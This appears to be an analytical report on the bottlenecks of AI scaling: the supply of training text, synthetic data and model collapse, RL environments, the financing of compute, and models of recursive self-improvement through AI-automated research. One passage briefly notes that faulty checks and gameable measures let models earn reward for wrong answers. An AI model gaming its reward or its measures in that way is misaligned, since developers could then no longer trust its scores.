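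| Pretraining run (FLOP) | Tokens needed | Share of 300 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ | 18 trillion | 6% |
| 10²⁷ | 58 trillion | 19% |
| 10²⁸ | 183 trillion | 61% |
| 10²⁹ | 577 trillion | 192% |

Villalobos and colleagues based their estimate of the stock on Google's index, which they put at 250 billion pages. An average page has about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about 4 bytes, so the index holds roughly 500 trillion tokens. Only 10% to 40% of that is good enough for training, judging by how much text other researchers could discard without hurting their models. Villalobos and colleagues then multiplied the remainder by three to five, because a model can train on the same text more than once. Their estimate of 300 trillion tokens therefore includes repeats, and is based on only 50 to 200 trillion distinct tokens.

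The paper forecasts when a single training run would use all of this data by combining the past growth of training datasets, about 2.4× a year, with a projection of training compute. The median date is 2028, with an 80% interval from 2026 to 2032. The date would be a year earlier if developers used five times as many tokens per parameter to get models that are cheaper to run.

In 2022 they had forecast that high-quality text would run out by 2024. This was too pessimistic, partly because they assumed that developers would need books and scientific papers for about half of their data. Carefully filtered web pages later turned out to work better than such a mix, which raised the estimated stock of text fivefold. The estimate rose further after researchers found that text can be reused.

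The newer forecast looks reasonable so far. If half of Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP went to pretraining, a balanced run with that much pretraining compute would have needed about 29 trillion tokens in mid-2025. If that number grows 2.2× a year, it reaches 300 trillion in mid-2028. But if no company has trained a larger model by the end of 2026, and fivefold annual growth in compute resumes only then, the date moves to late 2029. Moving compute from pretraining to RL also delays it, because RL uses no web text.

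Training data in other languages will run short much sooner than in English. *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* (Stan, 2026) reports that Chinese makes up 1.3% of web content. If Chinese pages are about as long as others, that is about 7 trillion tokens before filtering, less than half of what Meta used for Llama 3.1. The Chinese government plans to build national AI datasets by 2028.

### Training on the same text again

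Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained more than 400 models, with up to 9 billion parameters, to find out what repetition costs. One model made four passes through 44 billion tokens. Its loss was only 0.5% higher than that of an equally large model trained once on 178 billion different tokens. They summarised their results in a formula:

effective tokens = U × (1 + 15 × (1 − e^(−R/15)))

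Training a model on the same text four times is as useful as training it once on 3.7 times as much different text. Sixteen passes through the text are equivalent to 10.5 times as much, and no number of passes is equivalent to more than 16 times as much.

Later work found the 2023 formula too generous about repeated data, especially for large models. Under that formula, repetition can stop helping but never does harm, whereas real models eventually get worse because they memorise the text. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues, 2026) found that each extra pass does more harm than the one before, and that the harm grows with model size. In one test with 500 million unique tokens, the 2023 formula gave a model with 950 million parameters and seven passes. The paper's own formula gave 2.2 billion parameters and three passes, which used the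 same compute and lowered the loss from 2.96 to 2.88.

*Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) also found that larger models gain less from repetition. By its fitted formula, a model with 3 billion parameters and 20 tokens per parameter can gain at most the equivalent of about twice its original text, however many passes it makes. A trillion-parameter model would gain less than a fifth of its original text. The largest model in the study had 600 million parameters, so the trillion-parameter figure is a very long extrapolation. But if it is even roughly right, the stock of text for the largest models is much closer to 50 to 200 trillion tokens than to 300 trillion.

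Developers can reduce the harm from repetition by making it harder for a model to memorise text. Weight decay, a standard technique, shrinks the model's parameters slightly at every training step. Lovelace and colleagues found that using ten times the usual amount cut the harm by about 70%. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), Kim, Kotha and colleagues worked with a fixed supply of 200 million tokens. They used up to about 30 times the usual weight decay, trained several models separately and averaged their predictions. They estimate that the ordinary method would need 5.17 times as much text to match the best loss this approach could reach with unlimited compute. Averaging eight models takes more compute for every answer, but they could train one small model to imitate the group and keep 83% of the benefit.

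Hiding random words from the model during training also helps. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that this helped about as much as having 1.3 times as much text, even when combined with strong weight decay.

### Pictures, private messages and paid writers

Images and video could roughly double the stock of training data. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the internet holds about 10 trillion images and 10 trillion seconds of video. It counted each image or second as 22 tokens, for a total of about 400 trillion tokens. That figure assumes very compact encoding, whereas one model of the time used 1,024 tokens per image. It is also unclear how much a model learns about reasoning or writing from pictures. Video may be more useful for training robots. *Something changed in how AI gets fed* (Lorica, 2026) describes a project that turned about 1,900 hours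 of first-person footage into more than 18,000 hours of robot training data.

Private text is plentiful but hard to use. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that social media platforms and messaging apps each hold about a quadrillion tokens. Adding all of it would delay running out of data by only a year and a half, because demand grows so fast. Training on people's messages would also be a serious breach of privacy, and rival companies own the platforms. Lorica notes that public text is becoming harder to get too, because publishers increasingly set conditions on how AI companies may use it. Epoch AI expects copyright to reduce the quality of training data more than the quantity, because books and reputable news outlets are the sources most likely to be restricted.

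Paying people to write more wouldn't solve the problem. Ten million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would produce about 70 trillion words a year, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars.

### Text written by models

Models can produce text in almost any quantity. OpenAI's were reportedly generating 100 billion words a day by early 2024, or 36.5 trillion a year. It is harder to produce text that a new model can learn something from.

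One method is to have a model rewrite existing documents. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 200 million tokens of web text, using another model to rephrase each document up to 32 times. Training on the originals and the rephrased versions together worked as well as training on 1.48 times as much real text, and the gain had levelled off by the 32nd version. Inserting explanations of how each part of a document leads to the next did better, at 1.8 times. Some of this gain could have come from the model that did the writing, Llama 3.1 8B, which had trained on about 75,000 times as much text as the experiment started with.

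Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, removed that advantage. They trained a model on 5 billion tokens of web text, then had it rewrite the same text as tutorials, tables, lists of questions and answers, or mathematical explanations. They then trained a new model of the same size on a mixture of originals and rewrites. At every size up to 3 billion parameters, the new model beat the best model trained on the originals alone.

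This conflicts less than it might seem with Qin and colleagues' formula, which suggests that paraphrases become useless for models above 7 billion parameters. Roberts and colleagues' 3-billion-parameter model had fewer than two tokens of original text per parameter, and under the formula, paraphrases also have considerable value when text is that scarce. Neither group tested a very large model that was short of text.

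Rewriting takes compute too. In experiments with plentiful text, Roberts and colleagues found that the best share of rewritten text rose from under 10% in their smallest runs to 32% at 10²² FLOP. If the rewriting model is as large as the one being trained, rewriting 32% of the tokens increases the compute needed by about 21%, which is a small increase if the alternative is running out of text.

The amount of text needed grows with the square root of compute, so a method that has the same effect as m times as much text lets compute grow by a factor of m². The table shows how much longer the measured gains would let compute grow fivefold a year.

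| Method | Worth in text | Extra growth in compute | Time bought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding random words | 1.3× | 1.7× | 4 months |
| Rephrasing documents | 1.48× | 2.2× | 6 months |
| Inserting explanations | 1.8× | 3.2× | 9 months |
| Strong weight decay and averaged models | 5.17× | 27× | 2 years |

These gains come from experiments with 200 to 400 million tokens, roughly a millionth of the public stock. They may shrink at larger scale and may overlap when a developer combines methods, and each method can delay a data shortage only once.

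### Model collapse

Models can get worse when model-written text replaces human text in their training data. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) describes a 2024 experiment by Shumailov and colleagues in which each new model trained on the previous model's output. Over successive generations, the models lost information about the original data, an effect known as model collapse.

Chance alone can cause some of this loss. If one document in a thousand mentions a rare disease, a random sample of a thousand documents has a 37% chance of omitting it, and a model trained on that sample can't pass knowledge of the disease to the next model. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) describes the process as a random walk, in which each generation drifts a little further from the real data. If the models also make consistent errors, they drift faster.

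But developers have no reason to throw away the human text. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) found that collapse didn't occur when each generation trained on the original data plus all the synthetic data so far. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025), however, cites one result in which collapse persisted even when human and synthetic data were mixed, and an argument that accumulating data only delays it. Some of the disagreement arises because researchers use "model collapse" to mean at least four different things, from unlimited growth in error to a loss of variety.

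Adding new human text in every generation protects the model more reliably, but it becomes harder as training runs grow. If a company needs 2.2 times as much text each year and the supply of human text barely increases, the human share falls by about half every year once the company has used up the existing stock. Mixing in human text then protects the model less and less, unless the company can filter out bad synthetic text.

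### Tasks that a computer can check

Filtering works best where checking an answer is easier than producing it, as in programming and mathematics. A developer can generate thousands of attempts, keep the correct ones and train on those. DeepMind's AlphaZero was able to learn board games entirely from games against itself because the rules determine who has won.

RL relies on the same kind of check. It trains models in environments, each of which combines a task, a place to work on it (such as a software project with editing tools) and a way to score the result. A model can attempt one task many times, so a task can provide more training than a page of text. But tasks become less useful as models improve. If a model succeeds with probability p and the reward is either 1 or 0, the variance of the reward is p(1 − p). This is 0.25 when the model succeeds half the time and only 0.01 when it succeeds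 99% of the time. When nearly every attempt earns the same reward, the model has little to learn from comparing them. Companies therefore need a steady supply of harder tasks, which take skilled people longer to write.

Faulty checks also do more damage on hard tasks. If a model gets 1% of its answers right, and the check accepts every right answer but also 1% of the wrong ones, about half of the rewards go to wrong answers. If the model gets half of its answers right, the same check gives only about 1% of the rewards to wrong answers.

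Public figures on this market are sparse. The six largest Chinese AI companies spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling firms, according to a Forbes estimate in EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training*. Some of that pays for RL environments, but the estimate doesn't give the share. Demand for expert data is growing. Snorkel AI, which sells finished training datasets, increased its revenue 18-fold in a year, and its valuation tripled to more than $3.5 billion, according to 姚易安 (2026) in the Chinese news report *大模型竞争进入下半场*. Neither report gives the number of good environments or the share with faulty checks, so it is hard to tell how close companies are to a shortage.

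Experts can make parts of other fields checkable. At a New York cancer hospital, specialists working with Snorkel wrote eight rules for identifying patients with a certain type of cancer from their records. They refined the rules against 3,200 records that experts had labelled by hand, and the resulting model was 93% accurate. Answering this one narrow question took a lot of expert work, which suggests that covering medicine or law this way would be slow and expensive.

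Developers would spend much less if training on checkable tasks also improved other work. There is some evidence that skills transfer. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, RL on mathematics also improved a model's results on a planning puzzle, though a computer can check that puzzle too. Developers can use another model to judge essays or business plans. Epoch AI thinks this could work because judging a story is usually easier than writing a good one, but it warns that gains may level off if the judge makes mistakes. We can't tell from the speed-up since 2024 whether gains have spread to such work, because the measures that show the speed-up mostly cover programming and mathematics.

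### Has a shortage of text begun to slow pretraining?

A shortage of useful text probably didn't cause the long plateau in OpenAI's pretraining loss. Such a shortage should make loss level off even as companies add compute, but the larger GPT-4.5 had already reached a lower loss before the steep fall of 2026 ended the plateau. A lack of text hadn't stopped progress at OpenAI by late 2026.

The evidence is weaker for text in general, because OpenAI measured loss on its own code. Developers can generate and test new code more easily than most other writing, so loss on code could keep falling after good prose became scarce. Anthropic's loss, measured on different data, also kept falling in 2026. Patel and Han found in small-scale experiments that better data had saved more compute since 2019 than better models had, so the quality of text can improve even if the supply stops growing.

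Running out of text wouldn't stop progress at once, either, because a company could keep training larger models on the same 300 trillion tokens. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that this could bring the same gains as about 100 times more compute in balanced training before the loss levelled off. Each gain would take more compute than it would with fresh text, so the first sign of a shortage would be a loss that falls more slowly than expected from the growth in compute.

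## How long can spending on compute keep multiplying?

The leading AI companies can probably keep multiplying their compute fourfold a year until about 2028 or 2029. Until then, they can grow faster than the industry by taking a larger share of the world's chips. After that, fourfold growth would require world spending on AI chips and data centres to grow about 2.7× a year. Three years of that growth would raise spending from $1 trillion to about a sixth of the world's output. Slower growth could continue for much longer.

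### The room left in the world's chips

Epoch AI's Josh You estimated in May 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20% of the AI compute in operation at the end of 2025. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips and Anthropic probably more than 1 million, out of a world total of 12 to 16 million. Together with xAI and the AI labs inside Google and Meta, they probably still used less than half. The rest served smaller developers, models for images, biology and robotics, and recommendation systems like Instagram's. Josh You calls the estimates tentative, partly because outsiders can only guess how Google and Meta divide their chips between uses.

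OpenAI's compute grew about 4× a year through 2025, while the world's roughly tripled that year. You imagines that the two companies start with 20% between them and keep growing a third faster than the total. After t years their share is

20% × (4/3)ᵗ,

which reaches 40% in about two and a half years and 84% in five. If the five largest developers already hold nearly half and all grow at this rate, they fill the remaining room in about two and a half years.

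They will have to pay to take this compute, because other companies have reserved much of it under long contracts. Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2, more than it spent on all its compute in 2025. The price of renting AI chips also rose about 30% in the first months of 2026.

### What fourfold growth would cost after that

Once the leading companies' share of the world's compute stops rising, their compute can grow only as fast as the world total. Epoch AI estimates that computing power per dollar grows 1.49× a year, so quadrupling compute each year would then require spending to grow about 2.7× a year (4/1.49).

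A plausible figure for AI capital spending in 2027 is $1 trillion (You). Capital spending, or capex, is money spent on long-lived assets such as data centres and chips. The table multiplies that figure by 2.7 each year. It uses an assumed world output of $110 trillion in 2026, growing 3% a year. The last column gives the analysts' consensus from Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*. Hyperscalers are the largest cloud companies, chiefly Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle.

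| Year | Spending needed for 4× growth | Share of world output | Consensus for hyperscalers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | $1.0 trillion | 0.9% | $1.1 trillion |
| 2028 | $2.7 trillion | 2.3% | $1.2 trillion |
| 2029 | $7.2 trillion | 6% | $1.1 trillion |
| 2030 | $19.4 trillion | 16% | $1.2 trillion |

The 2029 figure is already larger than all private fixed investment in the United States, including houses, factories and machinery. Spending has also grown by less than 2.7× in every year of this boom. By Vanguard's figures, it grew 1.7× in 2025 and 1.9× in 2026.

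If spending levels off as the analysts expect, the leading companies will run out of world compute share to gain sooner than in You's illustration. On the consensus figures, the world's stock of AI compute would grow about 2.9× in 2026, 2.4× in 2027 and 1.9× in 2028. OpenAI and Anthropic could keep growing their compute 4× a year only by raising their combined share of that stock to between 73% and 97% by the end of 2028.

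### The case that revenue can carry it

Revenue at the two companies has recently grown faster than 2.7× a year. Their combined run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year, tripled in 2024, more than quadrupled in 2025, and rose from $30 billion to $105 billion in the first eight months of 2026 (You and Bye, *An update on AI’s most important number*, 2026). Anthropic's run rate alone had reached $81 billion by 31 October (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026*, 2026). OpenAI's was $50 billion at the end of November.

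You and Bye offer two explanations for this growth. It may be a temporary spurt that began when coding agents became good enough to be widely useful in late 2025. ChatGPT set off a similar spurt, with revenue growing more than tenfold in 2023 and then threefold in 2024. Alternatively, each new level of ability may open a new market, in which case revenue can keep growing as long as models keep improving. Even if models stopped improving, sales would continue to rise for a while as more people started using the existing ones.

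People who expected spending to level off have been wrong before. In December 2025, IEEE ComSoc (2025) reported a forecast of $600 billion in hyperscaler capital spending for 2026, and the total now looks likely to be nearer $800 billion. In spring 2026, S&P expected the five largest companies to spend $1 trillion a year by 2029, according to The DESK's *Hyperscaler spending rings credit alarm bells* (2026). By August it forecast more than $1.3 trillion by 2027, though that included SpaceX as a sixth company (S&P Global Ratings' *AI Infrastructure Investment To Exceed $1.3 Trillion By 2027*, 2026). The research firm TrendForce has also raised its forecast of 2027 growth from 50% to 60% for nine companies, four of them Chinese (Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*).

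These forecasts underestimated how much companies would spend, but that is weaker evidence about how much the spending will earn. Nvidia's sales rose more than fourfold in 2023 and have since grown about 70% a year, but they are also weaker evidence about earnings from AI, because cloud companies pay Nvidia when they buy chips, whether or not anyone later profits from using them.

In a model by Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, a professor at Columbia Business School, about 183 gigawatts of new US data-centre capacity is in operation by 2032. If half of revenue is left after running costs, this capacity would need about $3.7 trillion in revenue a year to return 10% on the investment, according to EconoTimes' *Five Cloud Firms Face a Projected $93.4 Billion Cash Flow Gap* (2026). Under other assumptions, the required revenue ranges from $2.3 trillion to $6.7 trillion a year.

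According to an estimate cited by You and Bye, the whole market for generative AI is approaching $200 billion a year. Reaching $3.7 trillion in six years would take growth of about 1.6× a year, far below the recent rate, so revenue could plausibly pay for a very large build-out. But for compute to grow 4× a year, revenue would also have to grow about 2.7× a year, unless investors cover a widening gap.

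### Cash flow, debt and two large customers

Investors have already begun to cover a shortfall. Liberty Street Economics' *AI’s Macroeconomic Challenges and Promises* (2026), from the New York Fed, points out that in the third quarter of 2025, the largest American technology companies for the first time spent more on capital investment than they earned from operations. For 2026, Van Nieuwerburgh projects capital spending of $800.5 billion at the five largest cloud companies, against operating cash flow of $707.1 billion. The spending figure includes projects unrelated to AI but excludes data centres that the companies lease.

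Analysts now expect the five major cloud companies' spending to exceed their cash flow in every year from 2026 to 2028, according to 金融界's *5.8万亿美元砸向AI！五大云厂商资本开支将耗尽经营现金流，2028年净债务预测翻倍* (2026), a Chinese news report on S&P research. The expected gap widened after the companies' autumn results, when analysts raised their spending forecasts for those three years by $189 billion but their cash-flow forecasts by only $102 billion. Between August and November, they also doubled their forecast of the companies' combined net debt in 2028, to $285 billion.

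In September, S&P Global's *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) judged that the AI boom had not yet developed the kind of financing that made the dot-com boom fragile. The main risk it named was that companies would switch from cash to debt before returns justified the spending. S&P divides past investment booms into four phases. Companies build, then strain to keep building as financing gets more expensive, then overshoot when new projects earn less than they cost to finance, and finally cut back while they absorb what they have built.

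The hyperscalers can still afford to borrow. Their forecast net debt for 2027 is $311 billion, less than six months of their 2026 operating cash flow. By June 2026 they had raised $255 billion from new shares and bonds, more than twice as much as in all of 2025, according to Axios' *Wall Street is raining unprecedented cash on the hyperscalers* (2026). However, an S&P executive warned in October that the companies may carry more AI-related debt than public information shows (EconoTimes' *S&P Executive Says Hyperscalers May Carry More AI Debt Than Is Visible* (2026)).

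Borrowing could probably support one more year of multiplying spending, but it seems unlikely to support several. If the hyperscalers' operating cash flow reaches $1 trillion in 2028 and they spend it on chips before anything else, they would still need to raise $1.7 trillion from investors to spend $2.7 trillion that year. That is nearly three times what they would raise in all of 2026 at the pace of its first months. If spending kept multiplying, they would need to raise about $6 trillion the following year.

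Much of the revenue that is supposed to repay this money depends on two customers. Alphabet, Microsoft, Oracle and Amazon have $2.5 trillion in signed contracts for future services, and 40% of that comes from OpenAI and Anthropic, which have both been losing money. Anthropic has committed to $900.9 billion in purchases and leases, nearly all for compute, and expects to incur $451.6 billion of that by the end of 2030. That averages almost $110 billion a year, about a third more than its October run rate.

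Anthropic will probably be able to pay for its compute if its revenue keeps growing at anything like the recent pace, but the company warned in its own filing that growth may slow sharply (Ehsan 2026, *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped*). Its revenue run rate rose from $65 billion at the end of July to $81 billion at the end of October, equivalent to about 2.4× a year. It also raised $81 billion when it sold shares to the public in November.

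OpenAI's position is weaker. *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) relays a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI's revenue run rate was the same at the end of November as two months earlier, and 20% below what the company had hoped. Insiders said customers had not increased their spending. OpenAI lost $13.5 billion from operations in the previous quarter and was struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round. Two flat months don't make a trend, especially after a quarter in which revenue grew 50%, but they show how quickly the growth that justifies these contracts can pause.

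There is also little evidence that the companies buying AI make money from it. In *Stanford’s 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road*, the journalist Ana Maria Constantin (2026) reports on the AI100 study, a five-yearly assessment of AI by a panel of experts. The 2026 panel found no economic effect in macroeconomic data or companies' returns, and concluded that "AI is not yet paying its way". The panel considers compute for frontier models too expensive and expects developers to rely more on better algorithms, smaller models and longer reasoning.

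The absence of an effect in macroeconomic data is weak evidence, because a $200 billion market is less than 0.2% of world output, and AI could be very profitable for many of its users without showing up there. Building data centres does show up. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) cites a forecaster's estimate that AI investment supplied about a fifth of US economic growth in the year to the fourth quarter of 2025. But that growth comes from the spending itself and would disappear if the spending stopped. The panel's point about companies' returns is harder to dismiss, because businesses will eventually stop paying for tools that don't earn back their price.

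### Economic growth that pays for the chips

Spending could keep multiplying for longer if AI made the economy itself grow much faster. AI systems would do more of the work, output would rise, and part of the extra output would pay for more chips, which would do still more work. You and Bye point out that if the two companies' revenue kept growing 3× a year, it would match the size of today's world economy in about six years. They argue that either the growth slows before then or AI transforms the economy, and they don't consider the extrapolation a reasonable forecast.

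Epoch AI built a model of this loop called GATE, the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model. It has three linked parts:

1. Investment in chips and research increases the supply of effective compute.
2. More effective compute lets AI do a larger share of the tasks in the economy.
3. AI and human workers produce output together with ordinary capital, and the economy reinvests some of that output in the first step.

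Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) reports that investment in compute could exceed 10% of world output, and that economic growth could run at 2 to 20 times its usual 3% a year while AI takes over more tasks. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) reports that growth can exceed 20% a year once AI can do just 30% of tasks.

A simplified version with labour alone shows why 30% is enough. Let f be the share of tasks that AI can do in practically unlimited amounts, and let all the human workers move to the other tasks. A number ρ, which is negative, sets how badly a shortage of one task holds back the rest. Output then rises by a factor of

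(1 − f)^((1 − ρ)/ρ).

GATE's default value for ρ is −0.65. When f is 30%, output rises by a factor of 0.7^(−2.54), or about 2.5. Over five years, that is growth of 20% a year. If the displaced workers can't move to other tasks, the exponent becomes 1/ρ and the factor falls to about 1.7. In both cases, the tasks that only people can do limit output, however cheap the other tasks become.

Several of GATE's assumptions push its results upwards. These are that enough compute can automate any task, that AI can replace people without robots or other equipment, and that training data never runs short. But the model also leaves out progress in technologies other than AI, which would make growth faster. Potlogea and Ho also ran it with three frictions: investors who are unsure how much AI will automate, developers who capture only part of the benefit of their research, and workers who can't change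 tasks. Growth still reached 12% a year when AI could do 40% of tasks.

GATE's default settings put optimal AI investment for 2025 at $25 trillion, about 60 times what the hyperscalers spent on capital projects that year. Adding the uncertainty and the uncaptured benefits only cuts the model's first-year investment from 24% of world output to around 15%. Potlogea and Ho think this should make people somewhat more confident that the world is investing too little, but accept that investors may see something important that the model misses. They consider GATE's default forecast of 23% growth in 2027 extremely unlikely.

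The model also leaves out financing. The technical paper, *GATE* (2025), describes a single planner who allocates the whole economy's resources, with no prices, wages or interest rates. The planner can put a fifth of world output into chips because the eventual benefits justify it. A real company has to find lenders who believe in those benefits and can wait for them. GATE therefore suggests that enormous investment could be worthwhile, but it doesn't show that anyone would provide the money.

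Wachter and Wachter work in the opposite direction, from the investment to the growth that would justify it. If the five largest companies are investing rationally, their projected spending in 2027 implies that productivity in the AI sector rises 2.7-fold (a figure unrelated to the 2.7× growth in spending above). The extra growth in GDP by 2030 totals between 5 and 58 percentage points, depending on whether further jumps in productivity follow. But this method assumes the companies' judgement is right, so it can't test that judgement. Forecasts that don't rely on it vary even more widely. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) found estimates of AI's contribution to annual growth ranging from 0.1% to 30%.

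Even the highest of these would not sustain fourfold growth in compute for long. Spending on AI can rise from 1% of world output to perhaps 20%, but the share must eventually stop rising, and spending then grows only as fast as the economy. If the economy grows 30% a year and chips improve at their present rate, compute then grows by 1.3 × 1.49, or about 1.9× a year. With ordinary economic growth of 3%, it grows about 1.5× a year. The rise to 20% of output would sustain fourfold growth for three years in an ordinary economy and about four years in one that grows 30% a year, or longer if AI also made chips improve much faster.

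### Slower growth and a stop

If spending stopped rising, compute would keep growing, because each year's money would buy better chips, adding to those already installed. Suppose spending freezes after a year in which the world's stock of AI compute tripled. If no chips wear out, the stock doubles in the first year of the freeze, grows 1.7× in the second and 1.6× in the third, and its growth then gradually slows toward 1.49× a year. If spending instead fell by half and stayed there, the stock would still grow about 1.5× a year. Retiring old chips would lower all of these rates somewhat.

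You therefore sees no reason to expect progress to stall around 2029, since companies can still research and train new models with a fixed amount of compute. A financial crash would hurt the companies that had borrowed most and could delay data centres still under construction. The chips already running would remain, and other companies could rent or buy them, probably at lower prices.

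## Can AI that does AI research steepen the curve without more chips?

AI that does AI research could speed up progress greatly without more chips. Nobody has shown that this speed-up would then keep causing further speed-ups, which a near-vertical curve requires. The most detailed public estimate suggests that today's feedback loop is too weak for that, but reasonable changes to the estimate's inputs would reverse that conclusion. The largest unknown is whether research can keep getting faster without many more chips for experiments.

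In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual task could design still better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. His argument leaves out the possibility that each improvement makes the next one harder to find.

### The feedback model

Economists describe the race between these two effects with an equation adapted from Charles Jones's 1995 model of innovation:

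(dA/dt)/A = k × R^λ × A^(−β)

- A is software quality. If A rises tenfold, a developer needs a tenth of the compute for the same result.
- R is research effort.
- λ measures how much extra effort helps. It is usually below 1, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work.
- β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as software improves.
- k is a constant.

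The left side is the proportional growth rate of A. When people do the research, a company must keep adding researchers to hold that rate steady. When AI does it, better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, so R rises in proportion to A. The equation then becomes

growth rate of A = k × A^(λ − β).

If λ is larger than β, the growth rate rises with the level reached, and growth is hyperbolic. If λ is smaller, growth slows. Every case in the table starts at 3× a year, with λ set at 0.6.

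| Years | Runaway (β = 0.4) | Threshold (β = 0.6) | Fading (β = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 3.5 | 3 | 2.7 |
| 2 | 18 | 9 | 6.2 |
| 3 | 217 | 27 | 13 |
| 4 | about 38,000 | 81 | 23 |

In the runaway case, each doubling takes 13% less time than the one before, and the formula reaches infinity after about four and a half years. In the fading case, each doubling takes 15% longer.

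A loop that fades instead of running away can still speed up progress a lot if AI greatly increases research effort when it takes over. If effort jumps 100-fold and λ is 0.6, progress becomes about 16 times as fast (100^0.6). Even with β at 0.8, growth returns to its old rate only after software has improved a further millionfold. This calculation assumes that nothing except researchers limits progress, which is probably false.

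The equation also treats better software only as a way to run more copies of an equally clever AI, leaving out AI companies' efforts to make AI more intelligent. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes the model as a "labour explosion" and a kind of lower bound, because AI could also work on making itself more intelligent. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes greater efficiency, which gives more AI research from each chip, from greater capability, which shrinks the share of research tasks that only people can do.

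### The case for a runaway

In their 2025 report for Forethought, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argue that progress would speed up in two stages. Soon after AI could do all AI research, companies could run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human ones. The pace of progress would jump, then keep rising if the ratio r = λ/β exceeded 1.

Researchers can estimate r from history. If software has improved at a steady rate while research effort grew, the two effects must have balanced, so

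r = growth rate of software quality / growth rate of research effort.

For example, if both triple every year, r is 1. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) reports that Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill found central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 in three subfields of AI research. If those estimates are right, diminishing returns alone would not prevent runaway progress, but the data are limited and the models are simple.

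Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, asks what METR's finding of faster progress at Anthropic adds. He splits the loop into three stages:

1. **Higher capability gives more research labour.** Davidson thinks this stage is much stronger than he used to. The amount of labour, adjusted for quality, grew fast while capability scores rose by only about two years' worth of progress.
2. **More labour gives more total research effort.** He raises his estimate slightly. Progress roughly doubled without faster growth in training compute, which counts against the view that extra labour barely helps. It doesn't test the view that compute caps the speed-up at several times today's pace.
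3. **More effort gives higher capability.** He raises this a little too, because METR thinks that factors other than AI contributed in late 2025.

Davidson argues that someone who doubts that AI caused the speed-up should raise their estimate of the third stage more, because something must explain the faster progress. This doesn't apply if Anthropic also hired faster or gave researchers more compute. He concludes that the evidence moderately favours accelerating progress but "could still go either way".

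In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel is more confident and expects superintelligence by 2030. He thinks AI research resembles mathematics, where in about three years AI went from adding four-digit numbers unreliably to solving a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Both fields have results that a computer can check. In AI research, these include pretraining loss and how quickly a model masters a video game it has never seen. Patel expects that once AI matches the best researchers, a year will bring as much progress as separated GPT-3 from GPT-6.

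Patel discusses the objection that choosing a measure models can't game is itself most of the work. He answers that real advances show up on many measures at once. The transformer, for example, began as a way to improve translation and turned out to help with almost everything. He also points out that better training data has come mainly from better filtering and synthetic text, which AI researchers can work on without expertise in other fields. But checking an idea in AI research can take far more compute than checking a proof. Testing a better training method may require a large training run, so Patel's comparison with mathematics is weakest where chips are scarce.

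### Is the loop strong enough now?

The technology writer Ramez Naam argues in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026) that the loop would need to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, "let alone run away". He still expects very rapid progress, and notes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

*Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Smith, 2026) summarises Naam's reasons. OpenAI's data show that AI can automate only short pieces of the research process. Because of diminishing returns, each gain in capability yields a smaller speed-up, and keeping up the pace takes exponentially more compute and money. Naam also saw no sign that progress was accelerating. In a later essay, he argued that large groups of AI agents are less effective than many people believe. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* similarly predicts more repeated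 and wasted work as companies add agents and compute.

Naam's chart of the loop's strength uses a model by a group of economists. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, follow an improvement once round the loop:

1. They assume that software efficiency and research effort both grow about 3× a year, so r is 1. Ten times the research effort eventually gives ten times the efficiency.
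2. Judging by the past effect of compute on ECI, ten times the efficiency adds about 15 ECI points.
3. The loop sustains an acceleration if those 15 points raise research effort more than tenfold, or by roughly 15% a point.

Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 alongside its first coding agent. To meet the threshold of 15% a point, research effort would have had to rise about twelvefold between the two models. Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold gain in a survey, or 9% a point. Cunningham and colleagues think even that is very likely too high, so they conclude that AI had not reached the threshold.

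Their central comparison implies that the loop is too weak by a factor of less than 2, while Naam puts the factor at 5 to 10. On their threshold, Naam's range would mean that AI had multiplied research effort by only 1.3 to 1.6 over those 16 points. That isn't absurd, given that technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times in a METR survey that Cunningham and colleagues cite. By the same arithmetic, those gains would make the loop 3.5 to 7 times too weak. However, not all of those workers were at leading AI companies, where people may get more from the tools.

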